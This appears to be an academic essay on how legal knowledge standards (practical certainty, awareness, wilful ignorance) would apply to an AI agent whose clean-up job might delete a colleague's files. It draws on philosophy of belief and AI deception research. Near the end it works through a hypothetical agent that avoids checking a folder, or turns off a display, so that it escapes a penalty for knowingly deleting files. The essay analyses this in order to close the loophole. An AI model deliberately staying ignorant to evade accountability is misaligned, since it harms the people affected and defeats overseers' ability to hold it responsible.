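Suppose two software agents are about to run the same clean-up job, and each has a credence of 0.99 that it will delete a colleague's files. The first plans as if the files will be gone, taking the folder off tomorrow's backup list and drafting an apology to the colleague, without considering what to do if the files survive. The second considers both outcomes when planning, weighting them 0.99 and 0.01. If outright belief only requires a credence above a fixed threshold, either both agents believe the files will be lost or neither does. Many philosophers would say that only the first agent believes this outright, because it has stopped considering the possibility that the files survive.

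This suggests a different reading of "practically certain", on which an agent might count as practically certain of a result if it decides as though the result were settled. Nobody then has to choose a number such as 0.99, because the agent's credence matters only through its effect on the agent's decisions. Macleod worried that jurors might already take "practically certain" to mean "certain for practical purposes".

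### Weatherson's condition

Weatherson (2005) gave a precise version of the idea in *Can We Do Without Pragmatic Encroachment?* On this account, believing something means treating it as true in practical reasoning. If an agent already treats a claim as true, supposing that the claim is true should not change its preferences.

Let H be the claim that running the job would delete the colleague's files. In its simplest form, the condition is that for every pair of options A and B,

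A ≥ B if and only if A ≥_H B

Here A ≥ B means that the agent ranks A at least as high as B, and A ≥_H B means that it does so on the supposition that H is true. Roughly, learning that H is true would not change how the agent ranks its options. (Weatherson uses supposition because learning something can also change what an agent wants.) The full condition requires the same match when the agent also supposes any further claim q that it is considering or that bears on its choice:

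A ≥_q B if and only if A ≥_(H and q) B

The options have to be *live*, meaning that the agent really could take them, and *salient*, meaning that it takes them seriously. Without this restriction, hardly anyone would believe anything about the world. For example, Weatherson believes that a statue won't wave back at a passer-by. A bet that costs a penny if the statue stays still, and pays eternal life in paradise if random quantum effects make it wave, is worth taking. It isn't worth taking given that the statue stays still. But nobody is offering this bet, so it doesn't count against his belief.

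Weatherson was responding to Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath, who had argued in 2002 that people are justified in believing a claim only if it is rational for them to prefer as if it were true. They concluded that practical interests affect what evidence can justify. Weatherson agrees about the cases, but he thinks that two people with the same evidence should have the same credence, and that their interests determine only whether that credence amounts to belief.

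In Weatherson's example, Harry and Louise run for a train that a fellow passenger says is a local. Each has a credence of about 0.9 that the passenger is right. If the train is an express, they will get home a few minutes late. That hardly matters to Louise, but Harry would miss the start of his daughter's soccer game. Louise should board and Harry should wait for the next train. Weatherson holds that only Louise believes the train is a local.

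### How the implied threshold moves

The condition doesn't include a credence threshold, but any particular set of options implies one. Suppose the user has told the clean-up agent to run the job tonight, and the agent only has to decide whether to copy the folder to a backup first. The agent loses 1 point if it makes the backup, which is sure to save the files, and 12 points if the files are lost. With a credence of 0.99 in H, it expects to lose 0.99 × 12 = 11.88 points without the backup and 1 point with it, so it makes the copy. If it supposes that H is true, the loss without the backup rises to 12 points and the loss with it stays at 1, so it would still make the copy. The ranking is the same in both cases, so the agent treats H as settled.

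However, the backup is worth having at any credence above 1/12, or about 0.083. In general, a precaution that costs c and prevents a loss of L is worth taking when

Cr(H) > c / L

An agent with a credence of only 0.1 in H would therefore meet the simplest form of the condition, even though it is not practically certain of H.

Now suppose the company lets its agents bet on whether a job will cause damage, and this agent can stake 1 point to win 500 if the files survive. With a credence of 0.99 in H, the bet has an expected value of (0.01 × 500) − (0.99 × 1) = 4.01 points, so the agent takes it. On the supposition that H is true, the bet is sure to lose, so the agent would decline. The ranking changes, and H is not settled. For a bet that risks s to win w, the agent declines only when

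Cr(H) > w / (w + s)

which here is 500/501, or about 0.998.

Options that the agent will never choose can also change the threshold. Suppose the agent can also leave the folder alone, for 0 points, and that running the job gains 10 points before any losses. Running it with a backup is then worth 9 points and is the best option at any credence in H above 0.083. But running it without a backup is worse than leaving the folder alone only if that credence is above 10/12, or about 0.833. The full ranking therefore matches the ranking given H only above this higher threshold.

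| Options | Credence needed to rank them as though H were given | Credence of 0.99 | Credence of 0.997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup or no backup | 0.083 | settled | settled |
| Backup, no backup or leave the folder alone | 0.833 | settled | settled |
| Take or decline a 500-to-1 bet that the files survive | 0.998 | not settled | not settled |

In his later book *Knowledge*, Weatherson (2024) accepts that the original condition made belief too easy to lose when there are many options. An agent that has chosen the backup need not have considered which of the two worse options is better.

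### Acting on a claim and reasoning from it

Both versions of the clean-up agent might make all the same choices, but only one ignores the possibility that the files will survive. In *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment*, Ross and Schroeder (2011) base their objection to Weatherson on this difference. They class his view, and on a natural reading Fantl and McGrath's, as one on which believing a claim is having enough credence in it, where practical circumstances determine how much is enough. They reply that an agent can have enough credence to act as if a claim were true and still never treat it as true.

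In their example, Renzo has to return a DVD before a shop closes. The express train costs $3 and will get him there on time. Another train costs $2 but has a 50% chance of missing his stop, in which case he would have to pay a $5 fine. Most people would ignore the tiny chance that the ticket scanner will reject their ticket and they will have to buy another. If Renzo includes that chance and puts it at 1 in 10,000, his expected cost is $3.0003 by the express and $4.5002 by the other train, so he takes the express, as he would have done anyway. He acts as if his ticket will work, but he reasoned from the premise that it very *probably* will.

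Ross and Schroeder propose that believing a claim involves an automatic disposition to treat it as true in reasoning. This disposition is a default that an agent can override when it notices that a mistake would have serious consequences. People need such defaults because nobody can consider every possibility to which they give some credence. No level of credence guarantees the disposition. Ross and Schroeder imagine someone who treats claims as true at credences between 0.99 and 0.999999 but who, above that range, becomes cautious and treats them as merely very probable.

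Ralph Wedgwood's 2012 account of outright belief is similar but keeps probabilities in the decision. He distinguishes the credence that reflects an agent's evidence from the practical credence that guides its choices. On his account, believing something outright means being stably disposed to give it a practical credence of 1, at least for normal purposes. A clean-up agent could have an evidence-based credence of 0.99 in a side effect and round it up to 1 when it plans.

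Roger Clarke and Daniel Greco do without this second kind of credence. Both hold that believing something is having credence 1 in it, and they avoid the conclusion that people believe almost nothing by making credence depend on context. On Clarke's account, an agent divides its credence among the possibilities it takes seriously at the time. If the files' survival is not among them, the agent has credence 1 that the files will be lost, and that credence may fall to 0.99 when someone mentions a permission setting that could save them. Greco gives more weight to the purposes of whoever is describing the agent, because he treats credences as part of a model of its behaviour, and different models suit different purposes. A court using Greco's approach would have to decide which model suited a criminal trial, and that choice could determine whether the defendant was certain.

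These accounts disagree about an agent that keeps the 1 per cent chance in all its calculations. The agent can meet Weatherson's 2005 condition, which depends only on its rankings. It doesn't believe in the loss on Ross and Schroeder's account or Wedgwood's, because it never treats the loss as true or rounds its credence up, and on Clarke's account its credence is simply below 1. This is troubling for a legal test, because a machine that calculated with exact probabilities could cause any amount of harm without ever believing that it would. Ross and Schroeder say that people with unlimited cognitive resources would not need outright belief, and they accept that their arguments depend on human limitations. A court that required their kind of belief could excuse a machine just for lacking those limitations.

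### Belief in an artificial agent

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues gave a behavioural definition of belief for artificial agents in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, a 2023 paper on deception. As Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) restate it in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, an agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim was true and would act differently if it observed that the claim was false. For the claim H, this means that

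action now = action after observing H

action after observing H ≠ action after observing not-H

Anyone who can vary what the agent observes can apply the definition without looking inside the system. Under the definition, an agent also can't believe both a claim and its negation, because it can't act in two different ways at once. If the agent would do the same thing whether H was true or false, its behaviour doesn't show what it believes about H.

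If running the job gains 10 points and deleting the files loses 12, a clean-up agent with a credence of 0.93 in H does not run the job. It would make the same choice after seeing the files in the folder, but would run the job after finding the folder empty. It therefore believes, by the definition, that the job would delete the files.

If the agent's credence in H were 0.8, however, running the job would be worth 10 − (0.8 × 12) = 0.4 points. The agent would run it, just as it would after finding the folder empty. The definition then implies that the agent believes the files are safe, even though its credence that they will be lost is 0.8. An agent can therefore act as though it had observed something while being far from certain of it.

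Researchers have since adopted parts of this approach. Starace and colleagues use it to define a deceptive algorithm as one that leads its target to accept a false claim but does not itself operate as though the claim were true. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) cites the 2023 paper for a working notion of deception, but leaves out intentions and other attitudes because the usefulness of attributing them to language models is unsettled.

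In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) applied a similar test to intention. An agent intended an outcome, roughly, if it would have acted differently had that outcome been guaranteed. They proved that this behavioural test matches a definition based on the agent's beliefs and values if the agent would choose optimally under every change to its environment and changes its choice only for a definite gain. In their first example, Bob sets fire to his garage for the insurance and destroys Alice's car as a side effect. They conclude that Bob did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still have started the fire if the car's destruction had been guaranteed. They also stipulate that Bob *knew* the car would burn, which the test for intention could not have established.

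Ward's later work relies less on choices to identify beliefs. In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) attribute beliefs to language models that answer questions consistently, but warn that this consistency might not carry over to other ways of measuring belief. In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Ward (2025) describes systems as agents to the extent that they adapt their actions *as if* they had beliefs and goals. All these approaches are difficult to apply in practice because a language model's beliefs change easily with its context, as *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out. Language models also tend to treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role, so telling a model that the files are in the folder may change the role it plays as well as its belief about the files.

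### Whether the gravest harms become the hardest to know

In a pair of cases from Ross and Schroeder, a friend tells Sarah that the sandwich on the right is almond butter and another is peanut butter. Sarah seems to know which is which when her guest has no allergies, but not when her guest is a nephew whom peanuts would kill, although her evidence is the same. If higher stakes demand more certainty, a legal standard built on this idea looks perverse, because the worse the harm, the easier it would be to deny knowing about it. An agent that was 99 per cent sure of deleting a few files could know that it would, while a bomber who was 99 per cent sure of killing the passengers might not. Commentators who want the required certainty to be the same in every case would object, and so would ordinary speakers, who ascribe knowledge more readily when a side effect is bad.

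This objection is partly mistaken about which stakes raise the threshold. The threshold depends on how much an agent loses by relying on a claim if it is false, compared with how much it gains by relying on it if it is true. Sarah's claim was that a sandwich was *safe*, and relying on it wrongly could have killed her nephew. Relying on a claim that harm will follow usually makes an agent more careful. If losing the files deducted 1,200 points instead of 12, the backup would be worth its 1 point at any credence above about 0.0008. Multiplying every value in a decision by 1,000 would not change the implied threshold. A claim of harm becomes harder to settle when the agent has more to gain if the harm does not happen.

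The conflict with a fixed legal standard remains, in a different form. Suppose D plants a bomb on an aircraft and is 99 per cent sure that it will kill the passengers. D then stakes 1 point at 500 to 1 on everyone surviving. D would not make this bet on the supposition that the passengers will die, so under Weatherson's condition D is not practically certain of their deaths. Seeing the odds did not change D's confidence, and no court should accept the bet as a defence.

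Ross and Schroeder would avoid this result with a principle they call *Stability*, according to which a fully rational agent doesn't change its beliefs just because its preferences or unrelated credences change. Their example is Stella, who is extremely confident that steel is stronger than Styrofoam but would not bet her life on it to win a penny. Weatherson's condition implies that she stops believing it when someone offers her the bet. Ross and Schroeder think she still believes it and has only overridden her disposition to rely on it.

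Weatherson replies that this makes Stella incoherent. If she believes that steel is stronger, and that the bet will win her a penny at no cost if steel is stronger, she should conclude that the bet will win her a penny at no cost. She prefers a penny to nothing, yet she rationally refuses the bet. Weatherson finds it more plausible that she has temporarily stopped believing that steel is stronger.

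Weatherson may be right about what a rational person believes while considering such a bet. But a criminal court asks how the defendant expected the act to turn out, and D's expectation was the same before and after the bet. Ross and Schroeder's account suits that question better, provided that the agent is disposed to treat claims as true at all.

Another repair would be to judge every agent by the same list of choices, whether or not it faces them. Wedgwood's reference to normal purposes suggests something like this. It would restore a single standard, but choosing the list would amount to choosing a threshold. If the longest odds on the list were 99 to 1 against H, an agent would treat H as settled only with a credence above 0.99, and it would need a credence of 1 if the list included every conceivable bet. Ross and Schroeder add that if the choices are separated from people's actual circumstances,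 the account can no longer explain why stakes matter in cases like Sarah's, as it was meant to.

Quanbeck and Worsnip (2025), in *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment*, defend a weaker connection between stakes and belief. On their view, when the evidence permits more than one attitude to a claim, practical considerations can favour one of them. This may help to explain what an agent can reasonably believe, but it doesn't solve the legal problem, because a court has to establish what the agent did believe.

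### An agent that doesn't care

A more serious difficulty is that many agents that knowingly cause harm are indifferent to it. Let v(A, H) be the value that an agent expects from option A if H is true, and v(A, not-H) the value that it expects if H is false. The overall expected value of A is

v(A) = Cr(H) × v(A, H) + (1 − Cr(H)) × v(A, not-H)

An agent is indifferent to H if v(A, H) = v(A, not-H) for every option A. Since the two weights add up to 1, v(A) also equals this value, whatever the agent's credence in H. The agent's overall ranking of its options is therefore the same as its ranking supposing H and its ranking supposing not-H, so it meets the simple condition for both H and not-H.

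For example, a clean-up agent that places no value on the colleague's files gains 10 points by running the job and 0 by doing nothing, whether or not the files survive. It counts as treating both their loss and their survival as settled, whether its credence in their loss is 0.997 or 0.003. The condition therefore can't distinguish an agent that expects to destroy the files from one that is almost sure they are safe.

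The problem also arises when the agent cares about the harm. Suppose the agent would lose 8 points if the files disappeared. Running the job is then worth 2 points if H is true and 10 if it is false, while doing nothing is worth 0 in either case. The agent prefers to run the job either way, so it again meets the condition for both claims. The same holds for any agent choosing between acting and doing nothing if the benefit outweighs the harm even when the harm is certain. Such agents don't aim at the harm and aren't deterred by it, and they are the main reason for having a separate category of knowledge.

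Ward and colleagues' 2023 definition avoids the contradiction because it doesn't identify what the indifferent agent believes. But it also fails to identify a belief in H from the decision to run the job. An agent that runs the job counts as believing H only if it would run it after observing H and refuse after observing not-H. An agent that is indifferent to the files, or would prefer to keep them, has no reason to refuse on learning that they are safe. Under this definition, that choice alone therefore can't show that the agent believed the job would delete the files, even if its credence was 0.9999.

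The exceptions are cases where the side effect is evidence about something the agent wants. Suppose D doesn't care about the passengers and plants the unreliable bomb because D prefers even a 1.5 per cent chance of an explosion, and so of the insurance money, to a shopping trip. D would also plant it after observing that it would kill the passengers, because that would mean it worked. After observing that it would not kill them, D would go shopping. D therefore meets the definition of believing that the bomb will kill the passengers, with a credence of 0.015, because D wants the payout and not because D expects anyone to die.

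### Repairing the condition for indifferent agents

Weatherson noticed a version of this problem in 2005. He believes that Julius Caesar had breakfast before crossing the Rubicon, but neither this claim nor its negation affects any choice he has to make. His solution treats believing and not believing a claim as additional options, and stipulates that an agent prefers to believe an otherwise eligible claim only if the agent's credence in it is above one half. An agent then cannot believe both H and not-H.

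Ross and Schroeder show that this is too weak. If a claim is independent of everything the agent is considering and makes no difference to its other choices, any credence above 0.5 is enough for belief. Someone who knows that an American penny has a 0.5005 chance of landing heads would have to believe that the next one tossed by a Lithuanian xylophonist will do so. In their other example, Gala has a credence of two-thirds in each of these claims:

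- The number of hairs in the left half of Salvador Dalí's moustache is not divisible by three.
- The number in the right half is not divisible by three.
- The number in at least one half is divisible by three.

Gala would believe all three claims, though they can't all be true. If the repair were applied to side effects, an indifferent agent would be practically certain of a harm at a credence of 0.51, while one facing a long-odds bet might need 0.998. People may well think worse of the indifferent agent, but that is no reason to call it surer of what would happen.

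Weatherson now accepts the criticism and has changed the theory. In the 2024 version, belief depends on what an agent starts from when it deliberates, as well as on the answers it reaches. An agent believes a claim only if there is some possible decision in which it would take the claim as given. In that decision, it would treat one option as sure to do at least as well as another because the claim is true in every possibility it considers. The agent must also give the same answer, for the same reasons, to any question it is currently interested in, whether or not it is told to assume the claim.

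This deals with the coin and the moustache, since hardly anyone would ignore the chance of tails. It also applies to the indifferent clean-up agent, because the possible decision can be about something other than whether to run the job. Suppose the agent can choose between two free tickets. One gives 50 points if the user approves of its work tonight, and the other gives 60 points if the user approves *and* the colleague's files are gone. If the agent takes the loss of the files as given, it will see at once that the 60-point ticket can't do worse.

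Its choice of ticket would not show that it had reasoned this way. If the user's approval doesn't depend on the files, an agent that calculates with a credence of 0.99 values the 60-point ticket at 0.99 × 60 = 59.4 points for every 50 points offered by the other, so it makes the same choice. An agent with a credence of only 0.85 would too, since its figure is 51. To tell whether the agent had reasoned this way, we would have to find out how it reached its choice, or give it a different choice whose outcome depended more precisely on its credence.

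The repaired theory is a better account of belief, but it still can't define practical certainty for a probabilistic agent. An agent that takes the folder off the backup list because the files will be gone gives good evidence that it is nearly sure of losing them. But another agent may be just as sure and still include in every calculation a 0.3 per cent chance that the files survive. If that agent runs the job anyway, a court should not conclude that it didn't know the files would be lost merely because it never rounded 0.997 up to 1.

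## Awareness, stored information and refusing to find out

An agent can have all the information it needs to foresee a side effect and never draw the conclusion. Suppose the company trained the clean-up agent on its internal documents, including a note in which the colleague mentioned keeping the only copies of some project files in the old folder. The agent runs the job without connecting the note to it. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person causes a result knowingly only if they are *aware* that it is practically certain, so someone has to decide whether the agent was aware of a fact it had stored but did not use.

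### Occurrent and dispositional belief

An *occurrent* belief is one that a person is consciously considering. A *dispositional* belief is stored and available when needed. Most people's belief that the Earth is round is dispositional for most of their lives. The Code does not specify which kind of belief awareness requires. The legal philosopher Douglas Husak has called it "scandalous" that scholars have not tried harder to understand awareness, and argues that awareness need not be occurrent. As Macleod explains this view, people are aware of something if they would acknowledge it when asked under normal conditions, even if they are not thinking about it.

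Husak's view gives sensible results for ordinary crimes. Simons imagines a burglar who enters a building well after dark without thinking about whether it is day or night. If the offence requires awareness of the risk that it is night, it would be odd to acquit the burglar for not having considered the question. Many crimes are also impulsive, and a person who shoves someone in an argument may not consciously think about injury. Simons therefore considers asking what the defendant would have concluded after "a moment's thought".

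This test can count carelessness as awareness. A driver who is talking on the phone knows that distracted drivers cause accidents, and would admit it if asked. If that general belief counted as awareness of the risk to a particular pedestrian, most negligent drivers would be reckless. Macleod gives an example, based on a Colorado case, in which Hall, a ski instructor, skis so dangerously that he hits and kills another skier. Hall was probably not considering the risk on the way down, but any instructor could have described it. The jury in the real case convicted him of negligence, which its instructions defined as failing to perceive the risk.

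Ordinary speakers switch between the two senses of belief. In one experiment that Macleod describes, a student called Kate has memorised the date of Queen Elizabeth's death but panics in the exam and feels sure she has forgotten it. She writes "1603", thinking it is a guess. Most participants said Kate knew the date but did not believe it. When researchers prompted other participants to think of belief as something stored, they said she both knew and believed it.

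The occurrent reading is also harder to apply to a machine, because if awareness meant conscious thought, a court would first have to decide whether the system was conscious. The dispositional reading avoids that question. Commentators also require only an intellectual acknowledgement that something is so, not emotion or inner conviction, so a model could be aware that it was about to delete the files without having feelings about them.

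### Where a model's information is

In the opening example, the colleague's note has left a trace only in the agent's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. Suppose a researcher could recover the fact with specialised tools, but the agent would not produce it if asked whether the job would delete anything important. The information could instead be in the agent's *context*, the text it is working from during the task, and still be of no use, for example if the note was on page 300 of a long file and the agent would overlook it even when asked.

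An agent might instead be ready to draw the conclusion but not have drawn it yet. If asked, it would say that the files were almost certain to be lost and give a credence of 0.997. Another agent might already have written this in its reasoning before it ran the job. The table shows which of these agents would know about the deletion on three readings of awareness, assuming that 0.997 is high enough.

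| State of the information | Awareness requires an actual thought | A ready answer is enough | Having the information is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the weights, recoverable only with special tools | does not know | does not know | knows |
| In the context, but the agent would overlook it | does not know | does not know | knows |
| The agent would draw the conclusion if asked | does not know | knows | knows |
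| The agent has written the conclusion down | knows | knows | knows |

Written reasoning is the closest visible counterpart to conscious thought, but it is a poor test of awareness by itself. A model can use information without writing it down, and a developer could make an agent appear less aware by training it to write less. Treating an agent as aware of all the information it has would be too broad, like saying that people know everything in every book they have read.

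The middle reading fits Husak's account, but asking a question can create the belief it was meant to detect. Most people can work out that 17 times 24 is 408, though they didn't believe it before someone asked. A model may also reason at length before it answers, which can change its conclusions. The test should therefore allow only a little further reasoning and no new information. The wording matters too, because asking "Does the job delete the colleague's only copies?" gives the agent a hint. Kate would have failed if asked whether she remembered the date, but passed if asked to write one down.

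An investigator can sometimes apply this test more fairly to a model than to a person. If the company saved the agent's state from just before it ran the job, the investigator can restore a copy and ask it a neutral question. The investigator can only question a human defendant months later, when the harm is already known.

The moment the investigator chooses also matters. Suppose the agent lists the folder on Monday, and by Thursday its software has dropped the listing from the context to make room for other text. If the agent decides on Thursday to run the job, it has forgotten about the files and does not know that the job will delete them. But if it scheduled Thursday's job on Monday, with the listing in view, it knew about the deletion when it made the decision.

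A bank robber who forgets that he is carrying a loaded gun does not seem to have an excuse, but a parent who forgets that a child is in the car may have one. Simons asks whether this distinction is defensible. One possible defence is that the robber presumably knew about the gun when he decided to bring it, while the parent never decided to leave the child behind.

### Training data and risk scores as evidence

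In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose that courts use the information inside an AI system as evidence about the people responsible for it. The system's goals would be evidence of human intent, its predictions of what people could foresee, and its safeguards of how much care they took. The system would not become a legal person or bear any blame.

The part about foresight relies on evidence from "embedded knowledge", meaning the facts and patterns a model has learned from its training data, and from the system's own risk assessments, such as confidence scores and logged warnings. Mukherjee and Chang argue that developers who train a model on documents describing a danger cannot later plead ignorance of it, just as a drug company cannot call a side effect unforeseeable when its own clinical data predicted it. Developers would then have *constructive knowledge*, which means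 the law treats them as knowing what they ought to have found out.

Constructive knowledge is useful for deciding who should pay for an accident, but it is not awareness. The Code already treats people who should have been aware of a risk as negligent. Mukherjee and Chang's comparison supports keeping constructive knowledge separate from awareness. They cite *The T. J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about tugboats that had no radio receivers to pick up weather warnings. They consider a developer's position arguably weaker than the tug operator's, because the operator had failed to acquire the means of knowledge, while the developer already has the warnings and ignores them. An unread warning makes the developer look more careless, but until somebody reads it, the developer still has only the means of knowledge.

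Training data are especially weak evidence of what anyone believed. A model trained on much of the internet has processed claims that a command is safe and claims that it is dangerous. If everything in the data counted as known, the developer would know both. The data can show that the relevant information was available, but an investigator would still have to find out whether the model could use it during the task.

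Risk scores are better evidence because a system calculates them for a particular case, but an investigator still has to check what the score measures. If a filter gives a text a score of 0.997 for "medical advice", the score may only measure how likely the text is to be about that topic, and the probability that the advice will hurt someone could be tiny.

It also matters who received the score. Suppose a separate monitoring program calculates a probability of 0.997 that the clean-up job will delete someone's only copies, and records it in a log that neither the agent nor any employee reads. If the agent's own credence is 0.3, it is no more aware of the danger than a driver whose passenger has seen a pedestrian and kept quiet. If the agent had used the score to choose its action, the score would be strong evidence that the agent was aware. An engineer who read the log before the job ran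 would be aware of the danger, whatever the agent believed.

A company might know more than any of its parts. Mukherjee and Chang draw on *Bank of New England*, a 1987 decision in which a federal appeals court approved combining what different employees knew to establish what their corporation knew. A court could extend this approach to a company's software, but that would be a large step. The court would then be describing the company's knowledge, not the agent's, and would treat the company as knowing a conclusion that no person or program had drawn.

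### A high probability and a contrary belief

Section 2.02(7) of the *Model Penal Code* makes knowledge of existing facts easier to prove. A person knows that a fact exists if they are "aware of a high probability of its existence", unless they "actually believe" that it does not exist. The subsection does not cover results, so knowing that conduct will cause a result still requires awareness that the result is practically certain.

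The standard for knowledge can therefore depend on how an offence describes the harm. If the agent is sure that it will delete a report, a credence of 0.8 that the report belongs to the colleague may be enough for knowledge, because ownership is an existing fact. If the agent is sure that the colleague owns the report but has a credence of 0.8 that the job will delete it, that credence is probably too low, because deletion is a result.

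Simons argues that the exception for contrary belief appears to make the subsection incoherent. If a high probability means more than 50 per cent, a courier who is aware of a high probability that a package contains drugs thinks that it probably does, and it is hard to see how the courier could also believe that it doesn't. Jonathan Marcus finds the combination difficult to imagine. Stephen Garvey holds that awareness of a high probability rules out the contrary belief, or at least holding it rationally.

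The objection is easy to state for an agent that has only credences. Let F be the fact, *h* the lowest credence that counts as a high probability, and *t* the lowest that counts as believing something. The exception applies only if

Cr(F) ≥ h and Cr(not-F) ≥ t

The two credences add up to 1, so both conditions can hold only if *h* + *t* is no more than 1. If *h* and *t* are both above one half, the exception never applies.

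Justice Anthony Kennedy took the opposite view in his dissent in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S. A.* (2011), a U.S. Supreme Court patent case. He wrote that someone can believe there is a high probability that certain acts "might infringe a patent" and still conclude that they do not. The word "might" makes this easier to accept, because a high probability that the acts might infringe is weaker than a high probability that they do. But Kennedy may also have meant that concluding something is different from finding it probable. For example, a father could admit that the evidence against his daughter is overwhelming and still believe that she is innocent.

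If outright belief is more than a high credence, an artificial agent could be in the father's position. Suppose the clean-up agent has a credence of 0.8 that the colleague's files are in the folder, but its planning software treats every old folder as empty unless told otherwise. On some accounts of outright belief, the agent believes that the files are not there. The exception should not apply to this agent, because it would excuse the agent for ignoring a danger it had recognised. It would also let a developer get every agent excused by building in the right assumptions.

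The exception has a more sensible use. Suppose a forecasting program gives a probability of 0.8 that the files are in the folder, but the agent knows that the program's data are a month old and that the colleague moved everything last week, so its own credence is 0.05. The agent can coherently be aware of a forecast of high probability and believe that the forecast is wrong. Strictly speaking, the exception is unnecessary here, since the agent is not aware of a high probability given everything it knows. It would still usefully remind jurors that the relevant credence is the defendant's own, not the one that a single striking piece of evidence would support on its own.

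### Jewell and Global-Tech

The subsection grew out of an older concern about *wilful ignorance*, which means suspecting a fact and deliberately not finding out. A well-known American example is *United States v. Jewell* (1976), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Charles Jewell drove into the United States with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment between the boot and the back seat. He testified that he did not know the marijuana was there. The jury could have disbelieved him, but it could also have found that he knew about the compartment, had good reason to suspect what was in it, and chose not to look.

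The trial judge told the jury that it could convict even if Jewell lacked positive knowledge, provided that his ignorance was entirely the result of a "conscious purpose" to avoid learning the truth. A majority of the Ninth Circuit rejected Jewell's argument that this instruction was wrong. Kennedy, then a member of that court, dissented, arguing that when a statute requires knowledge, judges may not substitute another state of mind because they think it equally blameworthy.

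Thirty-five years later, *Global-Tech* raised the issue again. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, had copied everything except the cosmetic features of a deep fryer made by SEB, a French company. Pentalpha had bought the fryer in Hong Kong, where it carried no American patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its own fryer infringed any patents, without telling him that it had copied SEB's. He failed to find SEB's patent and wrote a favourable opinion. SEB later sued Pentalpha for inducing other companies to infringe the patent, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that inducement requires knowledge of the infringement.

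The Court held that wilful ignorance would satisfy the requirement if the defendant believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The lower court had required only deliberate indifference to a known risk, which the justices thought too close to recklessness. They still upheld the verdict against Pentalpha, because they could see no reason for withholding information from the lawyer except to be able to deny knowledge later.

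Unlike these conditions, the Code does not require deliberate avoidance. A courier who is aware of a high probability that a package contains drugs and has no chance to look inside may know about them under section 2.02(7), but is not wilfully ignorant under *Global-Tech*. A courier who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of drugs and carefully avoids looking satisfies neither test. Simons points out that the Code's wording therefore misses the usual purpose of the doctrine, which is to punish people more severely when they lack knowledge for a culpable reason.

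The traditional justification is that wilfully ignorant people are as culpable as people who know. Kennedy called this a difficult moral question and suggested that the answer might depend on why a person stayed ignorant, giving the example of a lawyer who avoids learning that a client is lying in the witness box. The clean-up agent might have a good reason too, if company rules forbid it to read other people's folders (though it could still ask the colleague). Alex Sarch, whose work Macleod cites, suggests that a "duty of reasonable investigation" is critical in cases where wilful ignorance is as culpable as knowledge. On this approach, failing to check is a wrong in itself, and its seriousness depends on how strong the duty was.

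Kennedy also thought the doctrine unnecessary in many cases. The law often counts probabilistic judgments as knowledge, and a person who deliberately avoids confirming something may already believe it with good reason. The avoidance is then evidence of knowledge, so no substitute for knowledge is needed. This is a good argument about defendants whose credence was very high all along, but it doesn't apply to one whose credence really was 0.8.

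### What an answer is worth

Macleod observes that an easy check can have opposite effects on knowledge and blame. A courier who is 60 per cent sure that a briefcase contains drugs, and could easily open it, should not treat the matter as settled. On the account of everyday knowledge that Macleod favours, this makes it *less* natural to say that the courier knows. Yet failing to open the briefcase seems to make the courier more blameworthy.

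The worth of the check is its *value of information*, which is the expected value of choosing after learning the answer minus the expected value of choosing without it. Suppose the clean-up agent has a credence of 0.8 that the colleague's files are in the folder, and is sure the job will delete them if they are. It can list the contents with almost no effort. Running the job gains 10 points.

If losing the files subtracts 12 points, running the job without looking is worth 10 − (0.8 × 12) = 0.4 points. An agent that looks first will leave the folder alone if it finds the files and otherwise run the job for 10 points, so looking first is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 points. The information is worth 2 − 0.4 = 1.6 points, so the agent should look.

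If losing the files subtracts only 8 points, the agent will run the job whatever the listing shows. The job's expected value is 10 − (0.8 × 8) = 3.6 points with or without the listing, so the information is worth nothing to the agent and it doesn't look.

Suppose the company deducts a further 5 points from any agent that *knowingly* deletes someone's files, with a knowledge threshold of 0.99. An agent that already loses 8 points if the files are deleted can still run the job unchecked for an expected 10 − 0.8 × 8 = 3.6 points, because its credence of 0.8 is below the threshold. If it looks and finds the files, running the job would be worth 10 − 8 − 5 = −3, so it would have to stop. Looking first is therefore worth only 0.2 × 10 = 2 points. The information has a value of −1.6, and the agent would give up as much as 1.6 points to avoid seeing the listing.

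| Agent | Points lost with the files | Penalty for knowing deletion | Value without looking | Value of looking first | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would stop if it found the files | 12 | none | 0.4 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Would delete the files anyway | 8 | none | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Avoids the penalty | 8 | 5 | 3.6 | 2 | −1.6 |

If an agent's payoffs do not depend on what it knows, a free answer cannot lower its expected payoff, because the agent can always ignore it. The penalty changes this because knowing can reduce the agent's payoff. Treating an agent as knowing when it refuses an easy check would remove the incentive to avoid finding out. Running the job unchecked would then be worth 3.6 − (0.8 × 5) = −0.4 points, so the agent would do better to look.

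The agent that would delete the files anyway and the agent that avoids the penalty both run the job without looking, so that choice doesn't show which agent is which. An evaluator could offer to display the listing automatically. The agent that would delete the files anyway has no reason to object, while the agent avoiding the penalty would give something up to turn the display off. Pentalpha's silence was revealing for a similar reason. Telling the lawyer about SEB's fryer would have taken almost no effort and made his search more useful, so the company probably saw some advantage in his not finding the patent.

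The legal tests would divide these agents differently. *Global-Tech* requires a deliberate action to avoid learning the truth. An agent that turns off the display meets this requirement, but one that simply doesn't bother to look does not, even though it would have destroyed the files if it had known about them. Simons mentions a view, associated with Alan Michaels, that would limit wilful ignorance to people who would have acted the same way if they had known. The agent that would delete the files anyway meets this condition. Taken literally, the condition excuses the agent avoiding the penalty, because finding the files would have made it stop. To prevent this, the test should be what the agent would have done if knowing had carried no penalty.

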